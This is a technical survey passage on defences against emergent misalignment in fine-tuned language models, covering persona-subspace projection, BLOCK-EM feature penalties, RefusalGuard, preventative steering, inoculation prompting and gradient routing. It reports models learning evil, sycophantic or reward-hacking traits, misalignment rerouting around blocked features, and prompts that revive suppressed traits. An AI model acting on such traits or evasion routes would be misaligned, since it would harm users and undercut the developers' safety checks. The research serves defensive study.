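CAFT's directions come from a model that is already misaligned, or from its training data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in the original model before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model over that answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical in both runs, so the difference in their hidden representations comes from the description of the writer, not the content of the answer.

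Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code. The differences lay largely in the same directions in all four. For the training experiment, Nadaf took a four-dimensional subspace from these directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and projected it out of the residual stream while fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

A second experiment removed the subspace from the weight gradient rather than from the hidden representations. It trained only the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, and this filter stopped their updates from writing along the persona directions. In the table, adherence is how often the model still misbehaved on its training topic.

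| Training run | Misaligned on general questions | Adherence to trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Subspace removed from hidden representations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Writing matrices only, no filter | 26.7% | 90.2% |
| Writing matrices only, subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Writing matrices only, gradient restricted to subspace | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Projecting out a random four-dimensional subspace left misalignment at 27.5%, so the choice of directions mattered a great deal. However, the persona subspace may carry a larger share of the residual stream than a random one, and Nadaf did not control for that.

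The model stopped giving bad advice even on its training topic, so the fall from 27.7% to 0.0% is not evidence that the projection confined the behaviour. An untrained model would also score zero on both measures. Nadaf had required adherence to stay within five points of the ordinary run and reports its collapse as a clear failure. Nadaf also points out that both measures come from the same alignment score, so anything that makes every answer more aligned will lower both.

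The projection does not stop all learning, since a model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection reached full adherence. The collapse may have happened because giving reckless advice about one subject is already part of the reckless persona, so a model without the persona can't learn it. Writing insecure code may be easier to separate from the persona, which would explain why CAFT could preserve that skill.

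Adding the subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4% while its answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace is therefore enough to produce misalignment and seems necessary for the model to become misaligned, but once trained, the model may also express misalignment in other ways. These results come from one model, though Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt found a similar reduction from projection during training at two other model sizes.

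### Why filtering the gradient did nothing

Nadaf's explanation is that the model uses the persona subspace when it produces misaligned answers, but training causes the misalignment mostly through weight updates that don't point along the subspace. In one published misaligned model, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

Filtering the gradient can plausibly miss some movement along the persona directions, because later layers transform what earlier layers write to the residual stream. Suppose training changes a matrix at layer 10 so that it writes in a direction outside the subspace. The existing weights in later layers can turn that change into movement along the persona directions. Projecting the hidden representations removes this movement at each chosen layer, whichever weights caused it.

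The result also bears on the idea that leakage comes from overlapping gradients. On that account, the leak from $x$ to $z$ through one weight matrix is proportional to $(h_x \cdot h_z)(g_x \cdot g_z)$. If the columns of $U$ span the persona subspace, filtering the update changes this to

$$(h_x \cdot h_z)\left(g_x \cdot g_z - (U^{\top}g_x)\cdot(U^{\top}g_z)\right)$$

The filter removes only the part of the second factor that lies in four dimensions and leaves the first factor unchanged. If two tasks overlap mainly in the other 5,116 dimensions, the leak will barely change. This formula extends the overlap account and is not part of Nadaf's argument, but it shows that the filter's failure doesn't refute that account. The spillover theorem likewise concerns every direction in which training can move the weights, not just a few labelled ones.

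The gradient runs ended up almost equally misaligned with and without filtering, which counts against the simpler view that a developer could prevent misalignment by finding a harmful direction in the hidden representations and forbidding weight updates along it. The filtered and unfiltered runs trained the same two kinds of matrix, so they can be compared directly. They are not perfectly comparable with the runs that projected hidden representations, which trained seven kinds.

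Nadaf also measured overlap directly by calculating how much the first training step would shift the model's preference from aligned to misaligned answers. The cosine between the training step and the gradient of this preference was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, compared with 0.0000029 for a random direction. Gradients from all kinds of real text therefore overlap with the preference gradient, and the size of the overlap doesn't show which training data will cause harm.

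Nadaf used the same code in two datasets and changed only whether the user asked for it as educational material. The insecure version, which lacked the educational request, had the stronger effect, by about 7% of their shared baseline. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the model infers from the data what kind of author it is imitating. However, the trained models' answers didn't show the same difference. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

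### BLOCK-EM: a penalty on selected features

Projection removes a direction completely, whereas *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) leaves the features in place and adds a penalty when training pushes them the wrong way. Its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32.

They chose the features by comparing the original model with a version made misaligned by training on bad financial advice. Across 44 prompts, they found the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose average had fallen most. Many of these changes could be harmless side effects of fine-tuning, so they tested the features by steering. Pushing a relevant feature in the harmful direction should make the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way should make the misaligned model behave better.

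About 80 features remained. For each one, the researchers increased the steering strength until more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They then ranked the features by their effect at the strongest setting that stayed within this limit. The top 20 became the blocked set.

Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

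Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activation in the original model on the same response token. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the original model, a value of 1.5 in the model being trained adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a value of 0.7 adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only to features in these two sets, and only when they change in the unsafe direction.

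After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any rise in incoherence.

The features from the financial model also worked for other training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's datasets covered bad advice on finance, health, careers, law, education and cars, as well as code with security holes. Averaged over six domains, the 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% at $\lambda = 13{,}000$ and by about 95% at the highest settings. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and adherence to the trained behaviour fell by 4.1% relative to ordinary training.

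Adherence means giving the bad advice the model was trained to give, so a model can keep giving that narrow bad advice after an intervention removes most of the broader misalignment. This makes BLOCK-EM better evidence for confinement than the persona projection, even though the projection eliminated misalignment entirely. The adherence scores are somewhat imprecise because each domain had only 30 to 100 test prompts.

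The steering tests were essential for choosing which features to block. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply when the set of blocked features grew from 10 to 13, but blocking only the three added features had little effect, so the drop depended on blocking enough features together.

A set of 42 features taken from several misaligned models worked even better. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this set, with the reduction ranging from 95% to 98% and adherence to the trained behaviour rising by either 25% or 40%.

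### How misalignment returned

The main results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not come back and the model was producing the same behaviour in another way.

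Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The SAE's features might have changed meaning during training. The layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't constrain, might have learned to restore the behaviour. Or the model might have used directions at layer 20 that the 20 features didn't cover.

The evidence that the SAE's features kept their meanings is weak. The SAE could still reconstruct the hidden representations accurately after long training, but accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature still represents the same concept.

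The evidence about later layers is stronger. Misalignment returned even with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so its return didn't require changes to those layers. A second experiment used a model in which misalignment had returned after training with every layer free to change. Replacing its layer-20 representation of each generated token with the original model's reduced misalignment to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals, even though the later layers kept their trained weights. The harmful signal must therefore have already been present at layer 20.

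Rerouting through other directions is therefore the most likely explanation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reran their selection procedure on the model in which misalignment had returned and found new layer-20 features that could still control the misalignment. The new features were weaker, with an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set.

Superposition is one way this could happen. Suppose a harmful feature has unit direction $v$ and another feature with a similar effect has unit direction $w$, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Projecting out $v$ only shortens $w$ to 0.8, so most of the second feature is still available. A penalty on the first feature's activation may leave even more of the second feature. Once the first feature is suppressed, training may use the second, which it would not have used while the stronger first feature was available.

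Blocking all 100 old and new features together kept misalignment lower throughout long training but did not eliminate it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also suggest blocking features at several layers and adjusting the penalty during training. Each addition makes rerouting harder but also increases the risk of blocking something the task needs. In their experiments, large feature sets combined with strong penalties could destabilise training.

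Nadaf reports that the persona projection kept its effect in a second pass through the data. This might mean a hard projection resists rerouting better than a penalty does. But Nadaf's model hadn't learned even the narrow behaviour, so training had not yet produced any alternative route, and a longer run might produce one.

### Keeping ReFT edits away from refusal

A developer may also want to protect a useful behaviour from training. *RefusalGuard* does this for refusals by limiting which parts of the hidden representation a ReFT edit can change. It first finds a low-dimensional refusal subspace in the original model at each edited layer. If the columns of $B$ are an orthonormal basis for that subspace and $\delta = \Phi(h) - h$ is the change made by the edit, the method adds this penalty to the task loss:

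$$\lambda\,\lVert BB^{\top}\delta \rVert^2$$

The penalty applies only to the change the edit makes, so the model's existing refusal signal stays in $h$. CAFT would remove that signal during training.

For LoReFT, $\delta$ always lies in the span of the rows of $R$, so a developer could make the penalty exactly zero by choosing rows at right angles to $B$. *RefusalGuard* instead uses a soft penalty, which lets training make small changes inside the refusal subspace if they help enough with the task. With either approach, later layers can still turn an edit outside the subspace into a weaker refusal signal.

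The main test fine-tunes models on ten harmful examples and then measures how often harmful requests succeed. Ordinary ReFT, included for comparison, quickly weakened the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made harmful requests succeed more often, as LoRA did. So confining training to small edits of the hidden representations did not protect refusals by itself, and any protection has to come from the added penalty.

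The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA, circuit breakers and RepBend, another method that trains on hidden representations. The last two columns show accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Attack success, AdvBench: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, JailbreakBench: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
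| LoRA | 69.0 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 26.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 14.5 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60.4 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard nearly eliminated successful attacks, but mathematics accuracy was nine or ten points lower than with LoRA. The four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on mathematics and on safety. The table therefore shows a trade-off, but doesn't establish that RefusalGuard is more precise than the others. A model learns no mathematics from ten harmful examples, so the lower scores are probably a side effect of the methods themselves.

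The harmful examples directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests, and the method succeeds by preventing the model from learning to do so. This is also a different problem from confining a trained behaviour. A developer fine-tuning a model on harmless data needs to know whether the method preserves refusals and still lets the model learn the task. *RefusalGuard* tests this on mathematics, medicine and general instructions, which are closer to ordinary use than the ten-example attack.

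### KL penalties and a little good data

A developer can also try to keep trained behaviour from spreading to other tasks by penalising changes in the model's outputs or by adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. Neither method requires examining the model's internal representations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty over the same six domains. When the models adhered to the trained behaviour to a similar degree, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more. It also did better than preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. They varied the strength of each method, so the comparison doesn't depend on one badly chosen setting.

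The comparison may still be unfair to the KL penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu follow *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* in applying the penalty to the training data, which also limits how much the model learns the trained behaviour. Applying the penalty to unrelated prompts, as Soligo and colleagues did to get the narrow solution, avoids this.

One study compared such a KL penalty with six other methods on Qwen3-8B. The goal was to train the model to give harmful medical advice while keeping its other answers aligned, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers available to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading. Applying the KL penalty to those examples balanced the two aims better than more elaborate methods, including a penalty on drift in the hidden representations. Mixing the examples into the training data did not prevent misalignment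 unless they were weighted so heavily that the model learned less of the medical task.

The two uses of the same 300 examples probably have different effects because the model did not write the answers. Training on them teaches the model to reproduce their wording, which it can do without changing how it answers other questions. The KL penalty instead keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's at every token, so it constrains much more than the single answer in each example.

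Another of the seven methods removes from each training step the part that points along the gradient for the good examples. In the three-weight example, removing the part of the training input $a$ that lies along the other task's input $b$ leaves a multiple of $(1,2,-1)$, the direction of the narrow solution. The method therefore prevents the leak completely in a linear model with one other task. It works in that case because it uses the other task's own gradient, whereas Nadaf's filter used directions taken from hidden representations. A real model has many other tasks, and 300 examples give only a rough estimate of the gradients to avoid.

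Good examples also have to be close enough to the behaviour they are meant to protect. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of these, the user proposed an answer that was always correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at mathematics but also became more likely to agree with wrong answers. Examples of an assistant correcting greatest-common-divisor mistakes prevented this on greatest-common-divisor questions, but examples of it correcting mistakes about capital cities did not.

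Casademunt and colleagues concede that, for emergent misalignment, examples of good behaviour outside the training task probably work better than CAFT. They see CAFT as an option when such examples are unavailable. For instance, a model might behave well whenever a developer tests it but differently after deployment, so the developer would have no failures to write corrections for. CAFT could help only if the unwanted tendency appeared as a direction that someone could find and recognise. The researchers' three experiments all involved problems they already knew how to test for.

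## Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

CAFT removes an unwanted direction from the hidden representations during training, whereas preventative steering adds the direction during training and leaves it out at deployment. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. If the added vector already supplies the trait during training, changing the weights to produce it reduces the training loss by less.

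### Extracting and adding a persona vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow the original procedure. To get a vector for "evil", they have a language model answer questions that invite evil answers, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions not to be. A second model discards answers that don't fit. They then run the model they want to train over both sets of answers, average its hidden representations over all the response tokens at each layer, and subtract:

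$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{anti-trait}}$$

Unlike Nadaf's persona directions, this vector also reflects what evil answers tend to contain, because the two sets of answers differ. The usual choice of layer is the one where the vector steers the model most strongly, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

During fine-tuning, the software replaces $h$ with $h + \epsilon v$ at every token, keeping the strength $\epsilon$ fixed, and trains the weights on the ordinary token loss. After training, the developer removes the vector $v$ and keeps the weights.

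### A one-dimensional example

Suppose one number measures how far the model's hidden representations lie along the trait direction. It is 0 in the original model, and the training answers fit best when it is 3. If the weights have learned a shift of $w$ and the developer adds a shift of $s$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + s - 3)^2$$

Gradient descent stops when $w + s = 3$, so the weights' shift is $3 - s$. Only this shift remains after the developer removes the vector.

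| Shift added during training | Shift left in the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 |
| −3 | 6 |

If the vector supplies 3, the loss is zero from the start and the weights don't change. If it supplies 5, training lowers $w$ to offset the excess, and the deployed model shows less of the trait than the original did. Training also reduces the trait in a model that already has it. If $w$ starts at 3 and the vector supplies another 3, training brings $w$ down to 0.

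The vector supplies nothing in directions at right angles to it, so the weights still have to learn whatever the task needs there.

The example assumes that training moves the model along the trait direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports this movement in an unusual case, where a student model picks up a trait from number sequences written by a teacher model that has it. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the change in the student's hidden representations became steadily more aligned with the teacher's steering vector. When the teacher had written the numbers under a neutral prompt, the alignment stayed at about 0.1.

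### Learning new facts without learning to invent them

In the original paper, preventative steering suppressed evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) while largely preserving MMLU accuracy. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared this method with steering after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. The model has little way to tell a new true fact from an invented one, so learning the facts can also make it more likely to invent things.

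Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level, but cut fact accuracy to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU accuracy. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination by the same amount, kept fact accuracy at 79%, and did not lower MMLU accuracy.

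The two steering methods are matched on hallucination, so preventative steering clearly did better here. But Chen and Arditi don't report how much the ordinary model hallucinated when, during training, it had learned 79% of the facts, so some of the reduction in hallucination could come from learning fewer facts.

They also applied the method to medical data that does not induce any of the three traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. This matches the one-dimensional example, in which training with the vector shifts the model even when the data alone would not. Most developers would welcome this change, but it did not come from the training data.

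### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through an instruction instead of a vector. The developer puts a request for the unwanted trait in front of the training examples, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the request out at deployment. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog treats preventative steering as a variant of this method.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts told it to capitalise instead, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalisation less well, so the two traits were not perfectly separated.

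The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on three datasets, including insecure code. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction, so they had learned the task.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. Two experiments support this. In one, a prompt worded much like a working one, but with no mention of the bad behaviour, did not help. In the other, they taught a model to associate a persona's name with a trait. Prompts that relied on the association worked as inoculation only after this training.

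Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently. In one of their toy experiments, the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training answers showed, and training then reduced the trait. This is the text equivalent of adding 5 when fitting the data requires only 3. Prompts that elicit the trait more strongly tend to work better, but according to Anthropic's post, the correlation is noisy and longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

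*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Comparing the two methods

One study compared both methods in four settings, with three random seeds each. Gemma 2B learned mathematics from examples in which the assistant always agreed with the user. Qwen3-32B learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Mistral-Small-24B learned to exploit grading flaws in one setting and to answer mathematics questions in a mixture of languages in another.

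Preventative steering usually suppressed the unwanted trait at least as well as inoculation prompting. In the mathematics setting, it left less sycophancy without reducing mathematical ability, but only when the vector came from prompts similar to the training data. A vector from less similar prompts did worse than inoculation prompting. In the language setting, preventative steering suppressed Spanish more strongly than inoculation prompting did.

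Vectors were also easier to reverse and combine. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the model speak much more Spanish afterwards, as expected from the last row of the table above, whereas an instruction never to speak Spanish made it speak less. However, subtracting the evil vector did not increase misalignment in the trivia setting.

Both methods eliminated emergent misalignment in the two settings where it was measured, but this is weak evidence because the rates without any defence were only 2.6% and 1.4% on the eight standard questions.

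Inoculation prompting needs no access to hidden representations, so a developer can use it through a commercial fine-tuning service. It also doesn't intervene on those representations during training, so inspecting them later is a more independent check.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test with nine setups. Each training set taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one, and both normally spread to other prompts, so a method could not succeed just by preventing all generalisation. Of the four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs, ahead of CAFT and a KL penalty on neutral text. The KL penalty did worst on average, presumably because it also held back the wanted trait. It had looked much better in the medical experiment on Qwen3-8B, where the aim was to keep the trained behaviour narrow. The confidence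 intervals are wide, so the ranking of the four methods is tentative.

A prompt can supply a trait only if the model can and will produce it on request. Inoculation prompting did poorly in the three setups where this condition wasn't met. The traits were a cipher the model had not learned, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and the hate speech but not for the base model. Riché and colleagues also tried supplying the trait with a temporary LoRA addition, which worked in all three setups.

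### Effects on the training signal

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly using training answers that were openly evil. They added the vector at layer 20 with $\epsilon = 2$ and drew inoculation prompts at random from a set of three.

To choose comparable strengths for the two methods, they rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and measured how well the model still learned to capitalise. With neither method, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. At the chosen strengths, the figure was 50.8% with preventative steering and 54.8% with inoculation prompting, so each method blocked about half of the capitalisation, which was harmless. Stronger settings stopped the evil trait almost completely but also stopped the capitals. The inoculation figure may be unusually low because the training loss covered the prompt as well as the response, which makes inoculation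 suppress other traits more.

| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training (0–100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Evil score after training on milder data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Effect on a model that was already evil | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Loss on the evil answers before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Push along the vector at the start of training | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | +0.0023 |
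| Movement along the vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The push is the cosine between the vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden representation. A positive value means training strengthens the trait.

Preventative steering resembles adding too large a shift. The push changes sign, the trained model ends up further from the trait direction than the original model, and a model that was already evil becomes much less evil. Inoculation prompting looks more like adding roughly the right amount, since the push nearly vanishes and the loss falls. When Grant and colleagues used one fixed prompt instead of three, prompting reduced an existing trait somewhat more, but still far less than the vector did.

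The loss and the push are closely related. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden representation at token $t$, then

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t g_t \cdot v$$

The loss is lowest where this sum is zero. Beyond that strength, increasing $\epsilon$ raises the loss, and training counteracts the vector.

In the one-dimensional example, the model learns none of the trait at the strength where the loss is lowest. In the real model, the loss was lowest at $\epsilon = 0.75$, but the evil score after training was still 63.3 at $\epsilon = 1$ and fell to 2.8 only at $\epsilon = 9$. One likely reason is that the vector adds the same amount at every token, while the amount needed to fit the data varies from token to token.

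Another reason is that the trait does not lie along a single direction. Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, without adding anything to the hidden representations. After one pass through the data, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The model learned the trait through other directions, much as it did when Nadaf filtered persona directions out of the weight updates. Forcing the component to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if training continued this way beyond one pass.

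The sign of the push therefore matters, but it explains only part of preventative steering. Removing the component while the vector was present weakened the defence, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. The same removal made no difference to inoculation prompting.

The size of the push also did not predict which method would defend better. Preventative steering shifted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than inoculation prompting did, but the evil score afterwards was 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation prompting. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, preventative steering against hallucination reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

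### Prompts that bring the trait back

Models pass these tests partly by learning to show the trait only when the vector or instruction is present, but this association can't explain the whole defence. If it could, any vector or instruction should work as a cue, yet Grant and colleagues found that random vectors and irrelevant prompts left at least 95% of the evil trait in place. Much of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, which shows that association does play some part.

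With inoculation prompting, the cue is ordinary text that a user can type. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that leads them to identify as Hitler, and inoculated them with an instruction to answer personal questions as a famous twentieth-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. A different inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate again.

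Africa and Holmes tested inoculated models trained on reckless advice or unpopular tastes. In the cases where the test was informative, between 12% and 32% of answers to general questions were misaligned when a user typed the inoculation prompt. They then replaced the prompt with a new token, which they trained to represent the trait and deleted before deployment so that users could not type it. The corresponding rates were at most 8%. The trait is still in the model and returns if the developer restores the token.

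Users can't type a persona vector into a prompt, which may explain why preventative steering left weaker triggers in most of the four settings compared, though not in the grading-flaw setting. A prompt might still bring the trait back by moving the hidden representations to a place similar to where the vector moved them during training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to revive a suppressed behaviour produce hidden representations close to those from the inoculated training prompts. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

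### Drift along the trait direction

Some of the trait can also appear without a trigger. Africa and Holmes measured how dangerous a model's sports or financial advice was when the system prompt did not ask for bad advice. They call this leakage, although it is in the subject the model was trained on and not in other tasks. They compared leakage with drift, which is how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden representation at the start of the answer along the original model's direction for recklessness.

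Versions of a model that drifted more tended to give more dangerous advice. The experiment covered three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on both subjects, which makes six cases, and each case compared six versions trained with different defences or none. The rank correlation between drift and danger ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. That it was positive in all six cases is more persuasive than any one value, because with only six versions per case a correlation of 0.49 could easily arise by chance. The drift figures also come from a single random seed.

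This fits the one-dimensional example, where the shift that remains in the weights determines how much of the trait the deployed model shows. But that experiment did not include preventative steering, and the relation may not hold when comparing different methods. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, preventative steering moved the model by −7.0 along the evil direction and inoculation prompting moved it by +2.2, yet the two models had almost the same evil score. So low drift along one direction is not enough to show that a model hasn't learned the trait.

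### Effects on refusal

A persona vector can affect more than the trait it represents. Grant and colleagues found that a strong evil vector also reduced how much sycophancy a model learned, from 94.1 to 59.2, while a sycophancy vector did little to reduce evil. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* whether the method also changes how models handle harmful requests.

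The study fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at one layer with strengths from 0 to 3. It tested each model on harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded, and how strongly the model still showed the trained trait at the highest strength. Without the added vector, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

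| Training data and model | Attack success: no steering | Strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

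The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success occurred by strength 1.25, when the trait score was still above 96% in every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusal and that the vector counteracted this. If so, the vector greatly reduced leakage into refusal while the models kept the trained behaviour, which is close to the result sought in a matched comparison. But they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to answer.

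Tang and colleagues found only a weak effect on hallucination, whereas in Chen and Arditi's experiment hallucination returned to its original level. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on data that directly teaches the trait.

Adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning gave mixed results on the safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success did not change and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement, but compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench results got worse while XSTest results improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed, and coherence did not fall, so neither measure indicated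 that refusals had changed.

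## Routing a behaviour into parameters that can be removed

The model trained with BLOCK-EM's penalty eventually rerouted the bad advice through other features. Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but directs the learning into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. A persona vector can also be removed, but someone has to extract it before training, whereas gradient routing fills the removable part during training.

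### One labelled and one unlabelled example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward half of the training step, where the software computes gradients. On examples that the developer has labelled, the software multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a mask:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;\rightarrow\; m \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

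Here $a$ is the list of neuron outputs in a layer, and the mask $m$ is typically 1 for neurons in the chosen region and 0 for the rest. The mask can differ between examples, whereas training only the late layers treats every example the same way.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it knew about forests. About 20% of the stories contained a word such as "tree" or "woodland". The researchers added extra neurons to some layers before training.

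Suppose a labelled story contains the sentence "The owl slept in the tree". All the neurons, old and new, help predict "tree", so the loss produces a gradient for both groups. The mask blocks the gradient to the old neurons in the chosen layers, so training on this word updates only the new neurons in those layers.

If the labeller misses a story about a walk in the woods, the software applies no mask, and both groups of neurons learn from the story. After training, the developer deletes the new neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on other stories to repair the damage.

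When some forest stories had no label, routing and then removing the parameters eliminated more forest knowledge than data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

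### Absorption

Filtering fails when labels are incomplete because the model learns the behaviour from the unlabelled examples that remain. Routing keeps the labelled examples in the data, and Cloud and colleagues think this protects the rest of the network through an effect they call absorption. In their account, the labelled examples create useful features in the removable region, and those features also help the model predict unlabelled examples of the same kind. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, so other neurons have less to learn from them.

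A made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose a behaviour requires two weights to add up to 3. The weight $u$ stays in the model, and the developer will delete $v$. Labelled examples change only $v$, while unlabelled ones change both equally. If a share $p$ of the examples has labels and training mixes them evenly, $u$ ends at

$$u = 3\,\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

| Share of examples labelled | Behaviour left after routing and deletion | Behaviour left after filtering |
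|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even without labels, deleting $v$ removes half the behaviour, because the two weights share it. An experiment therefore needs a control that splits and deletes parameters without using the labels. For the same reason, deleting $v$ also removes half of any useful skill the model learns from unlabelled examples.

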